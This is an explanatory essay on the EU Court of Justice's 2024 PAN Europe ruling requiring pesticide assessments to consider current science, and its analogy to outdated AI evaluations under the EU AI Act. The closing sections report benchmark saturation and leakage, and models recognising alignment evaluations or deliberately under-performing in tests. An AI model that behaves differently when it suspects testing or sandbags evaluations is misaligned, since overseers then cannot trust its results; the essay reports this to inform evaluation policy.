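# The EU Court's PAN Europe ruling on current science, and what it means for outdated AI evaluations

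## What was the pesticide dispute, and what did the Court decide?

Pesticide regulators and the people who evaluate AI models both judge risk by agreed methods, which become outdated over time. The EU's highest court has ruled on what this means for pesticides, and its reasoning may apply to AI evaluation, though only by analogy.

A three-judge chamber of the Court of Justice decided *PAN Europe (Closer)*, Case C-308/22, on 25 April 2024. Pesticide Action Network Europe (PAN Europe), a non-profit association based in Brussels, had challenged the authorisation of an insecticide called Closer in a Dutch court. It argued that the assessors had judged the danger to bees using a guidance document from 2002, although a newer one had existed since 2013. The Court held that opponents of an authorisation may cite the most reliable science available, whatever its source or date.

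The judgment was a preliminary ruling. A national court that is unsure what EU law means can suspend its case and ask the Court of Justice. The Court interprets the law, and the national court then applies that interpretation to the facts and decides the case. The Court may also reword the questions to make its answers useful in the case, as it did here. It did not decide whether Closer harms bees or whether the Dutch authorisation was lawful.

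### How the EU authorises pesticides

Under *Regulation (EC) No 1107/2009*, the European Commission approves active substances, the ingredients that act on the pest, for the whole EU after a risk assessment by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). Each country must also authorise the plant protection product, which is the finished pesticide, before it can be sold there.

The regulation groups countries into three zones (north, centre and south) with comparable farming and climate, so that each country doesn't have to repeat the same work. Medina (2023) describes the steps in *Opinion of Advocate General Medina delivered on 28 September 2023*, the non-binding advice the Court received before it ruled. The applicant proposes one country as the examining state and applies there and in every other country of the zone where it wants to sell the pesticide. The examining state drafts a risk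 assessment, sends it to the other countries in the zone for comments, decides for its own territory and passes on the final report. The other countries, the deciding states, wait for this report and then have 120 days from receiving it to grant or refuse authorisation "on the basis of the conclusions" it contains.

Article 36(3) allows a deciding state to attach conditions and other measures to reduce risk. The state may refuse authorisation if those measures cannot address its concerns about health or the environment and, "due to its specific environmental or agricultural circumstances", it has substantiated reasons to think the product still poses an unacceptable risk.

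Most of the argument concerned three short passages. Article 29(1)(e) allows a country to authorise a product only if it meets the safety requirements "in the light of current scientific and technical knowledge". Those requirements include no harmful effect on human or animal health and no unacceptable effect on the environment. Article 36(1) requires the examining state to make an "independent, objective and transparent assessment" by the same standard of current knowledge, "using guidance documents available at the time of application". A guidance document tells assessors which tests and methods to use. Under Article 77, the Commission "may" adopt such documents, and EU lawmakers gave it a light advisory procedure for doing so because the documents are not binding.

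Article 36(1) requires an assessor to use both current knowledge and the available guidance, but it does not specify what to do when the two conflict.

### Closer and the two bee documents

On 30 April 2015 Dow AgroScience, which later became Corteva, asked the Netherlands to extend its authorisation of the pesticide Closer to cabbages and potatoes grown outdoors. It filed the same application across the central zone, with Ireland as the examining state. The active substance in Closer is sulfoxaflor, which the Commission approved in July 2015.

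Ireland finished its assessment in 2016. It evaluated the effects on bees using the *Guidance Document on Terrestrial Ecotoxicology* of 17 October 2002. The Court attributed this document to EFSA, but *How Can New Scientific and Technical Knowledge Affect the Authorisation* (Mattioli, 2025), a case note on the judgment, lists it as a Commission document. EFSA had published guidance specifically for bees on 4 July 2013, at the Commission's request, but Ireland did not use it. According to a Dutch government note to the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, *Bijlage*, 2024), this was because the Commission had not formally adopted the 2013 guidance by the time of the assessment.

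In an appraisal in the Officiële Bekendmakingen, the official Dutch publications, the Dutch government attributed the delay to too few member states supporting the document as a whole. EFSA had not worked out some parts, such as the requirements on chronic toxicity (harm from long exposure), well enough for assessors to apply them. PAN Europe told the Dutch court that several countries rejected the document because applying it could lead to bans on certain products.

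In July 2019 a majority of member states agreed to put a very small part of the 2013 bee guidance into effect, Agence Europe reported in *Pesticides and bees*. The European Parliament then vetoed the proposal and called for the whole document, according to Simon Delso's *Bee Guidance Document Saga*, a slide deck from the campaign group BeeLife. The Commission and the member states had meanwhile asked EFSA to revise the guidance in light of newer science, and EFSA's *Risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* (2023) summarises the revision. In July 2025 Robinson's *EFSA Activities Focused on Protecting Biodiversity* still listed the 2002 document as the one in place, the 2013 version as "never endorsed" and the 2023 version as awaiting endorsement. In May 2026 PAN Europe complained to the Commission that the vote on the accompanying rules kept being postponed. The old method remained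 official because governments could not agree to replace it, even though EFSA had a newer one ready.

The Dutch Plant Protection Products and Biocides Approval Board (Ctgb) followed Ireland's assessment and extended the authorisation on 5 April 2019. It added a restriction that barred growers from spraying while the crop was in flower or while bees and bumblebees were actively visiting it, allowed them to treat potatoes only after flowering, and required them to remove self-propagating plants before those flowered. PAN Europe objected, and the Ctgb rejected the objection on 5 February 2020. PAN Europe then asked the College van Beroep voor het bedrijfsleven, the Dutch administrative court of appeal for trade and industry, to annul the rejection.

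PAN Europe argued that Ireland had not assessed Closer by current knowledge. Medina recorded its argument that the 2002 guidance document does not address sublethal or chronic effects, exposure through weeds, effects on reproduction, or effects on bumblebees and solitary bees. Nothing in the regulation requires a majority of member states to back a guidance document before an assessor may use it, and Belgium had been applying the 2013 document since November 2016. PAN Europe also argued that the EU-level assessment of sulfoxaflor had used the 2013 method and found a high risk to bees on Dow's own data, but that nobody then considered that finding when assessing Closer. The Dutch minister described the EU-level assessment more modestly, in answers that the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, published in its 2019–2020 session. The minister said that it had focused on acute toxicity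 to honeybees, and that fuller data on chronic toxicity and on bumblebees came as additional information. PAN Europe called the restriction on spraying insufficient and unenforceable.

The Ctgb relied on legal certainty, the principle that rules must be clear and their effects predictable for those subject to them. In the board's view, the rules in force on the date of application govern, because applicants must be able to find out the conditions when they apply. The board also argued that a guidance document is "available" only if the Commission has adopted it. The Commission had not adopted the 2013 document because the science was uncertain and the member states disagreed. In any event, the board said, its restriction had eliminated the risk because the board had authorised no use on flowering crops.

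Corteva, which had joined the case, went further and argued that legal certainty requires authorities to assess an application using the scientific knowledge that existed when the company submitted it. This argument alone would not have excluded the 2013 document, which EFSA had published almost two years before the application, but it would have excluded any knowledge that emerged between the application in April 2015 and the Dutch decision four years later.

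### The questions and the answers

On 3 May 2022 the Dutch court suspended the case and referred five questions to the Court of Justice. The Court gave four answers, addressing the last two questions together.

| What the Dutch court asked | What the Court answered |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Does the deciding state have any discretion to depart from the examining state's assessment, and if so, how much? | It may depart from the assessment in the situations referred to in the second subparagraph of Article 36(3), in particular where it has the most reliable scientific and technical data, which the examining state did not take into account and which identify an unacceptable risk to human or animal health or to the environment (paragraph 70). |
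| 2. If it has little or no discretion, how does the right to an effective remedy take effect? Can a party fully challenge the assessment before the deciding state's courts? | A court ruling on the lawfulness of the deciding state's decision, in the light of the substantive and procedural conditions in Article 36(2) and (3), may take the assessment's conclusions into consideration. It cannot substitute its own assessment of the scientific and technical facts for that of the competent national authorities (paragraph 76). |
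| 3. If the deciding state or its court finds that the assessment rests on insufficient grounds, how far must the deciding state involve the examining state in preparing a properly reasoned one? | It need not involve the examining state in a fresh assessment where it finds the existing one insufficiently reasoned in the light of its concerns about health or the environment, in connection with circumstances specific to its territory (paragraph 84). |
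| 4. May the examining state rely exclusively on adopted guidance documents, even if the knowledge in them is no longer fully up to date? 5. If not, may it add knowledge from guidance documents that still await adoption, or must it take account of all available knowledge? | A party that challenges an authorisation in the deciding state can draw on the most reliable scientific and technical data available. Such data "may be raised before the authorities or the courts" there, to show that the examining state's assessment is insufficiently reasoned (paragraph 110). |

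The Court answered question 1 by looking at the rule on withdrawal. A country must withdraw an authorisation once it finds, in the light of current knowledge, that the product harms health or has unacceptable effects on the environment, so it would make little sense to oblige the same country to grant the authorisation in the first place. In paragraph 67 the Court said more broadly that no deciding state can be obliged to authorise a product when scientific or technical knowledge identifies an unacceptable risk.

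Paragraph 70 is narrower because it is tied to Article 36(3), whose second subparagraph concerns risks that arise from a country's "specific environmental or agricultural circumstances". New findings about sulfoxaflor's effects on bees are not specific to Dutch soil or farming. The Court treated better data as one of the situations that the subparagraph covers "in particular", but did not explain how general science fits a clause about local conditions. To be safe, a deciding state would presumably rely on both better data and local conditions.

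The Court reworded questions 4 and 5 before answering them, because they concerned what Ireland had to do, while the lawsuit was about a decision of the Ctgb. The reworded questions concerned what a challenger may bring up in the Netherlands, so the Dutch court did not get the yes or no it had asked for. The Court's view on the original question 4, whether assessors may look no further than adopted guidance, is in its reasoning.

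### Why the guidance documents do not set the limit

The Court of Justice began with the wording (paragraphs 89 to 92). Article 29(1)(e) refers only to current scientific and technical knowledge. Under earlier case law on Article 36(1), authorities must take account of the most reliable data available and the most recent international research, and must not always give the applicant's own studies the most weight. Nothing in Article 29(1)(e) or Article 36(2) suggests that authorities and courts should consider only certain categories of knowledge based on source or date.

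The remaining difficulty was the reference to guidance documents "available at the time of application". The Court held in paragraph 93 that these words do not require the examining state to rely solely on those documents if it considers that they "do not sufficiently reflect" current knowledge. It added in paragraph 94 that the documents are not binding. Because the Commission "may" adopt guidance but does not have to, there may be none for some products, and the examining state must then be able to use the most reliable science and the latest research. The Court did not explain how this reasoning extends from missing guidance to outdated guidance, although Medina had done so in advising it. The extension is natural, since assessors who can work without any guidance can also work when the guidance is outdated. On this view, the Court did not need to decide whether "available" means published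 or adopted.

The surrounding rules support the same conclusion (paragraphs 95 to 100). Under the EU's uniform principles for evaluating pesticides, member states must consider other relevant scientific information that they can reasonably possess about a product's possible adverse effects. Under Article 44, they may review an authorisation at any time if there are signs that the product no longer meets the requirements, and they must withdraw or amend it where scientific developments allow growers to change how they use the product or how much they use. Article 56 requires authorisation holders to report immediately any new information suggesting that the product no longer meets the criteria, including relevant assessments by international organisations and non-EU authorities.

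If a country had to ignore new findings while an application was pending, it would have to grant an authorisation that it was bound to withdraw straight afterwards. This comparison is behind the answer to question 1. It also counts against the argument that, because these two articles provide a procedure for science that arrives after authorisation, new findings should be left to that procedure.

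Paragraphs 101 to 103 deal with the regulation's purpose, a high level of protection for health and the environment. The Court reasoned that letting challengers raise relevant, reliable and current knowledge serves that purpose. The regulation rests on the precautionary principle, which lets authorities take protective measures while the science on a risk is still uncertain. But as Mattioli sums up the earlier case law, authorities cannot act on scientifically unproven hypotheses; they need a risk assessment based on the most reliable and up-to-date evidence, and their measures must be proportionate to the risk. An authority that uses a superseded method is therefore badly placed to apply the principle.

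The Court of Justice then addressed Corteva's objection based on legal certainty (paragraphs 104 to 109). It accepted that this principle requires rules to be clear, precise and predictable in their effect, but held that "in the specific field" of pesticide authorisations it must be weighed against the precautionary principle. If information emerges that a substance or product is harmful, the Commission and the member states may have to withdraw the approval or authorisation and, where necessary, take emergency measures. Such steps can take effect immediately and can even bar the use of existing stocks. Applicants can therefore expect knowledge to change during the procedure and the life of the authorisation, and taking account of science that did not exist when they applied does not breach legal certainty.

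Companies still lose some predictability, because they know their product will be judged by current knowledge but the tests it has to pass may change along the way. Mattioli thinks the judgment does reduce legal certainty and may also weaken the mutual recognition of authorisations between countries, which many member states were already reluctant to practise. In its note to the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch government treated it as settled that businesses are supposed to take changes in the science into account.

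### What national judges may review

The right to raise new science in court would be of little use if the court could not look at the examining state's assessment at all. Article 36(3) mentions legal challenges only against refusals, which would help only companies. But the Court of Justice cited its earlier case law, under which third parties with an interest must also have an effective remedy. Because the deciding state bases its decision on the assessment's conclusions, a judge reviewing that decision must consider those conclusions among the facts (paragraphs 72 and 73).

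Because these decisions rest on assessments of highly complex scientific and technical facts, judges may not substitute their own view of those facts for the authority's (paragraph 74). They can examine whether the decision meets the substantive and procedural conditions of the regulation (paragraph 75). In a case like Closer, a judge could presumably find that an assessment which ignores chronic effects on bees, despite reliable data on them, does not give adequate reasons for its conclusion. But the judge could not find that the product is too dangerous for bees, which remains a question for the Ctgb.

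No Dutch court applied the EU Court's answers to Closer. According to Simon Delso, an assessment of sulfoxaflor by the 2013 method had found unacceptable risks, and in 2022 the EU limited the substance to greenhouses. On 17 October of that year Corteva asked the Ctgb to withdraw Closer's use on open crops, and the Ctgb did so a month later, well before the EU Court ruled. The College van Beroep voor het bedrijfsleven (2024) declared the appeal inadmissible on 15 October 2024 because PAN Europe already had what it had sued for. PAN Europe argued that it still needed a judgment because the Ctgb did not intend to apply the EU Court's answers correctly. The Dutch court did not accept this as a reason to continue. It held that the Ctgb will have to follow those answers in future decisions, and that PAN Europe can bring a new case if it does not.

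## How strong is the duty to use current science, and what has happened since?

The Dutch court expected the Ctgb to follow the EU Court's answers in future decisions, but the board and PAN Europe disagree about how much those answers require. PAN Europe's *EU Court*, a statement on the rulings, says, as most summaries do, that countries "must ensure" that they take the most up-to-date knowledge into account. The Dutch board saw the ruling as more of a freedom than a duty. Four days after the judgment, Ctgb's *European Court of Justice ruling clarifies European frameworks for plant protection products* (2024) said the ruling "appears to give national competent authorities more leeway" to depart from another country's assessment.

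### "May" and "must" in the two judgments

Medina had written in point 74 of the Opinion that where guidance documents are missing or obsolete, countries "are obliged" to base their assessments and decisions on other sources that contain the most recent knowledge. Point 76 applies this to both examining and deciding states, for which the guidance is a reference point but not a limit. The answer Medina drafted for the Court (point 87) is softer, providing only that a country "should take into account" pertinent, reliable and current knowledge from any source. Medina probably meant an obligation both times, because that word appears in the summary at the head of the Opinion.

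The Court of Justice did not adopt that answer. In paragraph 90 it restated the duty to take account of reliable and recent science, which comes from *Blaise*, a 2019 judgment that upheld the pesticide regulation. But the Court worded its formal answers as permissions. A deciding state "may depart" from the examining state's assessment, and newer data "may be raised" against an authorisation.

The Court used the word "may" partly because the Dutch court had asked whether a deciding state has any discretion. A country still cannot authorise a product it has found to be harmful, because Article 29 rules that out. Under paragraph 67, a country may withdraw an existing authorisation if the most reliable knowledge indicates only that there may be harmful effects, but it must withdraw the authorisation once it finds harm.

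The Closer judgment is much less clear about how thoroughly an authority must investigate before it reaches any conclusion. Under paragraph 93, an examining state can go beyond the guidance documents "where it considers" that they are outdated, so the state makes the initial decision about whether they are.

A companion judgment from the same day, in Joined Cases C-309/22 and C-310/22, goes further. It concerned two fungicides, Pitcher from Adama and Dagonis from BASF, which the Ctgb had authorised in 2019. PAN Europe argued that each contained an active substance that disrupts the hormone system (an endocrine disruptor). The Ctgb declined to examine this because the EU had already approved the substances. According to MRF (2024), a Danish report of the judgment with a commentary, the Commission and the Dutch and Greek governments sided with the companies, arguing that a national check would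 upset the division of labour between the EU and the member states. Only the Czech government supported PAN Europe.

The Court sided with PAN Europe. A country cannot reopen the Commission's approval of a substance, but it also cannot authorise a product automatically because the substance is approved. Under Article 29(1)(e), the country must itself check that the product has no immediate or delayed harmful effect on human health. In its formal answer, the Court held that the authority "is required" to take endocrine-disrupting effects on humans into account, using the relevant and reliable knowledge available when it examines the application. The English wording comes from Cuatrecasas' *CJEU ruling*, a law firm's summary.

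It is debatable whether the same duty covers bees, cancer or nerve damage, because the Court's formal answer mentions only endocrine disruption. The knowledge at issue also had unusually strong support. EU law had contained criteria for identifying endocrine disruptors since November 2018, and the Court noted that they rested on World Health Organization definitions with the broadest agreement among scientists. The 2013 bee guidance never had that kind of backing from governments.

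The Court's reasoning is broader than its answer, however. Article 29(1)(e) applies to every safety requirement, and the Court repeated in both judgments that nothing in it limits authorities to certain categories of knowledge. For environmental effects, the regulation refers to scientific methods "accepted by" EFSA, not by the member states, and EFSA wrote the bee guidance itself. Authorities probably have a general duty to consider relevant and reliable science, though the Court has stated this in a binding answer only for endocrine disruption.

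### "Most reliable" is not "most recent"

The common summary also treats two different standards, "most recent" and "most reliable", as one. Medina equated "current" knowledge with "the most recent", and pointed out that the German text of Article 36(1) uses the word for "newest" while the Dutch text omits "current". The Court's formal answers refer to the "most reliable" data. Paragraph 90 uses both standards, but for different things, referring to the most reliable data and the most recent results of research.

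The Court held that authorities may not exclude knowledge because of its date, but it did not hold that the newest finding must prevail. A new study may have a small sample or may not have been repeated, and an older, larger experiment may then deserve more weight. Newer methods are not always better either. The 2013 bee guidance was more up to date than the 2002 document but, as the Dutch government said, parts of it were not yet worked out well enough to apply.

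In practice, an authority has to read the recent research but can still decide against it if it explains why. The Court treated the duty to give reasons as part of sound administration, and a challenger has to show that an assessment is "insufficiently reasoned". In *No good hiding behind others*, an analysis of both judgments, Knuth writes that the Court strengthened "precautionary fact-finding duties", which is a more accurate label than a duty to follow the latest science.

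### What the Dutch courts and the Ctgb did next

All three Dutch cases went back to the College van Beroep voor het bedrijfsleven, and only the two about fungicides tested the duty.

The Closer ruling of 15 October 2024 did not reach the merits, but PAN Europe has since relied on one sentence in it. In that sentence, the College van Beroep voor het bedrijfsleven remarked that the Ctgb must always decide on the specific product and use against the background of the available scientific knowledge. The court said this to explain why a judgment on Closer would be of little use in later cases, so the sentence is weak authority for a general duty.

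The ruling of 16 January 2025 on Dagonis, in which the disputed substance was difenoconazole, is more informative. According to PAN Europe's *PAN successfully challenges pesticide product authorisation*, the Ctgb had refused to look at recent studies because EFSA had assessed the substance before its approval in 2008. That approval should have ended in 2018, but the EU had extended it six times without completing a new assessment. In the passages PAN Europe translated, the Dutch court called the Ctgb's decision "negligently prepared".

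By then the Ctgb had a fallback argument, that the studies were insufficient to identify difenoconazole as an endocrine disruptor. The court did not say this was wrong, but it said the Ctgb must give proper reasons if it thinks the studies are not relevant and reliable knowledge. It also held that the examination of an application continues until the authority has decided on any objection, so science that appears during the objection counts too. The Ctgb had six months to make a new decision based on all the facts at that time.

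PAN Europe called this a major victory, but the court had overturned only the rejection of PAN Europe's objection. It had not overturned the authorisation of Dagonis, which stayed on the market. Ctgb postponed the expiry of that authorisation to 15 March 2027 in *Registratie gewasbeschermingsmiddelen en biociden*, a notice in the Dutch official gazette.

The Pitcher case shows that an authority can comply and still reach the same result. After a Dutch ruling of 25 February 2025, the Ctgb reconsidered the whole decision and added a risk assessment of the disputed substance, fludioxonil. On 23 July 2025 it left the authorisation in place, according to Ctgb's *Registratie gewasbeschermingsmiddelen en biociden* (2025). The dispute may not be over, as PAN Europe's *Key lessons from recent EU Court rulings on Pesticide Regulation* (2026), a letter to the Commission, lists fludioxonil among the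 substances that EFSA has identified as endocrine disruptors.

The Ctgb had meanwhile changed its general working method for all applications pending on 1 November 2024 or submitted later. It now accepts that it may always rely on the latest relevant and credible knowledge, and that it must depart from another country's conclusion if that knowledge points to endocrine disruption in humans. It will also use new guidelines as soon as EFSA or a similar body publishes them, even before they are final, which would have covered the 2013 bee guidance. The board will explain in each decision which method it used and why.

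The two conditions are that the new guideline is stricter than the old one and that the board can apply it to data the applicant has already supplied. The first fits the precautionary principle, although it delays the use of newer methods that are more accurate but more lenient. The second is harder to defend. Old methods are often outdated because they didn't require certain data, such as data on the chronic effects on bees that PAN Europe complained about. If the board keeps using an old method because those data are missing, applicants still won't have to supply them, so the gap will remain.

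Article 37 of the regulation lets the examining state ask the applicant for more information. According to PAN Europe, the EU's General Court went further on 22 October 2025, saying in a case about co-formulants (the other ingredients in pesticides) that countries must request additional data when an application contains too little.

PAN Europe thinks the Ctgb has misread the rulings altogether. In *EU Court verdict on recent scientific insights in pesticide authorisations* (2025), a letter of 17 February to the heads of national authorities, PAN Europe attacked a presentation that the Ctgb had given to the Commission, EFSA and other member states in December 2024. According to the letter, the Ctgb said that the rulings concern only endocrine effects in humans and only pending applications, and that scientific knowledge means studies that follow official test guidelines and come from a contract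 laboratory or an academic institution.

PAN Europe has the better argument on the last point. The Court refused to distinguish between scientific knowledge based on its source, and a rule that admits only guideline studies would impose on the data the same limit that the Court had removed from the methods. The two sides are closer on endocrine effects than the letter suggests. The Ctgb's published method allows it to use new science about any risk, and the two sides disagree about whether it has to.

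PAN Europe's letter also overreaches in telling the authorities that every decision now requires a full literature search on each active substance and each co-formulant. Neither judgment mentions such a search. The EU's uniform principles require countries to consider information "they can reasonably possess", which surely covers studies that an objector submits, and probably a basic search, but not necessarily everything ever published. Under Article 44, countries "may" review the authorisation of a product already on the market at any time, but the article doesn't require them to keep reviewing every product.

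The dispute also reached the Dutch parliament, where a committee asked the agriculture minister in January 2025 to respond to a letter from PAN Netherlands accusing the Ctgb of undermining the rule of law (Directoraat-generaal Agro, *Verzoek om reactie op brief PAN Nederland m.b.t. ondermijning van de rechtsstaat*, 2025).

### France

Medina recounts that the French administrative court in Nice suspended the authorisations of Closer and a related product, Transform, in 2017, long before the EU Court's ruling. The Nice court did so because of uncertainty about environmental risks, including the effects on bees.

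In September 2025 the administrative court of appeal in Paris ruled on outdated risk assessment across the French system. Environmental associations had sued the state over pesticide damage to biodiversity. The court found the state at fault for failing to assess products against the latest scientific knowledge. It ordered the state to do so and to re-examine existing authorisations where necessary. This remedy is wider than those PAN Europe obtained in the Netherlands, where each ruling concerned one product and the association had to start again with the next.

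### Mattioli's objections

Mattioli welcomes the extra scrutiny but thinks it weakens mutual recognition and legal certainty. Under the regulation's mutual recognition procedure, a company with an authorisation in one country can apply for the same authorisation in another based on the first. The Closer judgment gives governments another ground for doing their own assessment instead. The Court acknowledged, in paragraph 79, that the regulation has no specific procedure for settling such disagreements between countries.

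Some of these drawbacks existed before 2024. Mutual recognition was always conditional, since Article 36(3) let a country refuse a product because of local conditions. A country that refuses must also give the applicant and the Commission a scientific or technical justification. As for legal certainty, a company that obtains an authorisation based on old science can lose it as soon as a country acts on the new science, and losing a product later is not obviously better for the company than failing to get it approved.

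The objection about divergence is stronger. If one country applies a new method and its neighbour does not, farmers on either side of the border work under different rules even though the risk to bees is the same. The best remedy is to update the common guidance promptly, but member states had failed to do that for bees for more than a decade. Until they do, countries can keep their decisions uniform only by all staying with the older, worse method.

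Finally, Mattioli considers it "very unlikely" that the authorities will implement the judgments properly unless the EU or the member states tighten the requirements, because the authorities have shown "serious deficiencies" in independence and transparency. The Dutch record partly supports this. The Ctgb changed its method within about six months, but in the Dagonis case a court had to make it explain why it had set the new studies aside.

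Outside challengers can partly make up for this weakness, but slowly. PAN Europe objected to Dagonis about five years before it won. Associations also need the right to sue. According to MRF's commentary, the EU Court has denied an environmental organisation standing to challenge the renewal of an active substance at EU level, but a later judgment suggests that such organisations can challenge product authorisations in national courts.

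### The attempt to change the regulation

In December 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the pesticide regulation as part of a wider package on food and feed safety. One reason it gave was that the requirement to use current knowledge had led countries to assess products differently, which resembles Mattioli's point about divergence. The proposal includes a new Article 36(3), which PAN Europe reads as tying countries to the science in the last EU-level assessment of the active substance.

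If PAN Europe is right, the effect would depend heavily on how old the EU-level assessment is. It would be severe for Dagonis. The last completed assessment of difenoconazole dates from before 2008, so the studies that the Dutch court told the Ctgb to consider would be excluded until the EU finished its review. But for Closer, a rule that bound Ireland to the EU-level science could have helped PAN Europe, because by PAN Europe's own account the EU-level assessment of sulfoxaflor was more up to date than Ireland's assessment of the product.

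Such a rule would therefore be easier to defend if the EU reassessed substances on time. PAN Europe's 2026 letter describes a General Court judgment of 19 November 2025 about dimoxystrobin, whose approval the Commission had extended seven times. The court held that the Commission may not extend approvals automatically or systematically, and must limit each extension to the time it needs to finish the review. PAN Europe complained that the Commission still kept proposing extensions for large numbers of substances.

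EU lawmakers can rewrite Article 36, since the Court was interpreting their text. The reasoning behind the judgment would be harder to remove. If Articles 29 and 44 stayed the same, the conflict between a duty to grant an authorisation and a duty to withdraw it would return. The precautionary principle is also part of the EU treaties, which a regulation cannot override.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on its negotiating mandate in June 2026. The change can become law only if the Council and the European Parliament agree on the same text. Until an amendment takes effect, authorities must apply Article 36 as the Court interpreted it in 2024.

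## How do AI evaluations go out of date, and what does EU law require of them?

The bee guidance that Ireland used for Closer was more than twelve years old when Dow applied. Tests of AI models can become obsolete in little more than a year.

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves, so that people can judge its risks. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. Others are more open-ended, such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. Benchmarks are especially likely to become outdated as models advance, because they have to stay the same for scores from different years to be comparable.

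### Four ways an evaluation ages

A test can no longer separate models once they reach the top of its scale. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. When it launched the hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro then solved 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI (*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026).

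Epoch had revised the benchmark in June 2026, cutting Tier 4 from 48 problems to 43, so the scores are not strictly comparable. According to systems-analysis.ru, two of the 43 are public and the main scores count only the other 41. On that basis, Astra missed one problem. A far better model could solve only one more, so Tier 4 could not show how much better it was.

Skill at mathematics is not dangerous in itself, but the same thing has happened to a test of cyberattack skills. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 100%, up from 78.5% for its predecessor. Astra scored 42.4% on a related test, ExploitGym, so that test can still measure improvement. A perfect score shows that a model has crossed any danger threshold the test can measure, but not how far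 past it the model is or whether the next model is more dangerous.

Test items can also leak into training data, so a model may repeat an answer instead of working it out. ExploitBench uses old vulnerabilities, which people have often discussed online. OpenAI was concerned that its model's exposure to them had affected the results, so it built a new version using vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. That version will have the same problem once developers train models on data from those months.

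Another protection is to keep some test problems secret. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, while Epoch held back the other 20. If leakage had raised the scores, OpenAI's models should have done better on the 28. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the 20 Epoch held back. On the easier tiers, OpenAI had all the problems but only some of the solutions. The model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, so Epoch found no clear sign of leakage, though with so few Tier 4 problems its check could have detected only a large effect.

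Better tools and prompting can draw out abilities that the original test missed. Evaluators call this elicitation. On ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning benchmark, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software, while OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% with a custom adapter (Buntz, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, 2026). A second attempt can also raise the total, as when GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in one run but eight across two.

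The standard software is fairer for comparing models from different companies, but the higher score matters more for judging risk if users could build something like the adapter themselves. A test from last year may therefore understate what people can do with the same model today.

The fourth problem is that models may suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. This does not prove that the model behaved differently as a result, but it makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use. A test can therefore lose its value when newer models recognise it, even if older models did not.

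### What the AI Act requires for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task, and for high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses such as hiring. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Pearce, a lawyer at K&L Gates, explains that it postponed the high-risk rules but kept the duties for general-purpose models on schedule. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force.

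The strictest duties apply to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. Article 55(1)(a) requires these providers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing. The state of the art, like the "current scientific and technical knowledge" in the pesticide regulation, changes without any change to the law. The requirement that protocols be "standardised" can conflict with this, because experts need time to agree on a standard, and the best test may be too new to have one. The Act does not specify what a provider should do if the standardised protocol is out of date.

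Article 51 determines which models have systemic risk. The main criterion is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, judged by suitable tools and benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model meets this criterion if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. Providers can try to rebut the presumption.

This threshold is a fixed number, so it becomes outdated as computing gets cheaper and training gets more efficient. In a statement among artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the people who drafted the EU's safety code for these models wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They thought the threshold may have been appropriate when the Act passed and it covered a handful of models, but warned that it might soon stop working.

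Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. This is much quicker than amending the Act, but the 10^25 threshold still applies until the Commission changes it.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's number of parameters, training data, results on benchmarks and evaluations, autonomy, tools, and number of users. The Commission may also update these criteria by delegated act.

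Two further articles let the EU react to new evidence about a particular model. Article 90 allows a scientific panel of independent experts to send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk group. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself if the provider's information is insufficient or if the Office is investigating systemic risks, especially after an alert. The Office can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts. Neither article requires the panel or the Office to act, but if they do, they can use new methods as soon as they exist, because neither article prescribes a test.

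### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55(2) lets providers use a code of practice to show that they comply until a harmonised standard is available. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety and security commitments. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

The chapter defines state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that providers of the most capable models accept as best at a given time. A company therefore cannot defend an old test by pointing out that its competitors use it. It may use a less advanced method only if that method can conclusively rule out the risk.

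Several of the Code's requirements correspond to ways that evaluations go out of date. Signatories must ensure their results are valid, for example by keeping test data out of training. They must use state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches the skills of people likely to misuse the model and the tools its users are expected to have. They must also minimise the risk of deception during tests, which the Code defines to include a model detecting an evaluation and deliberately under-performing.

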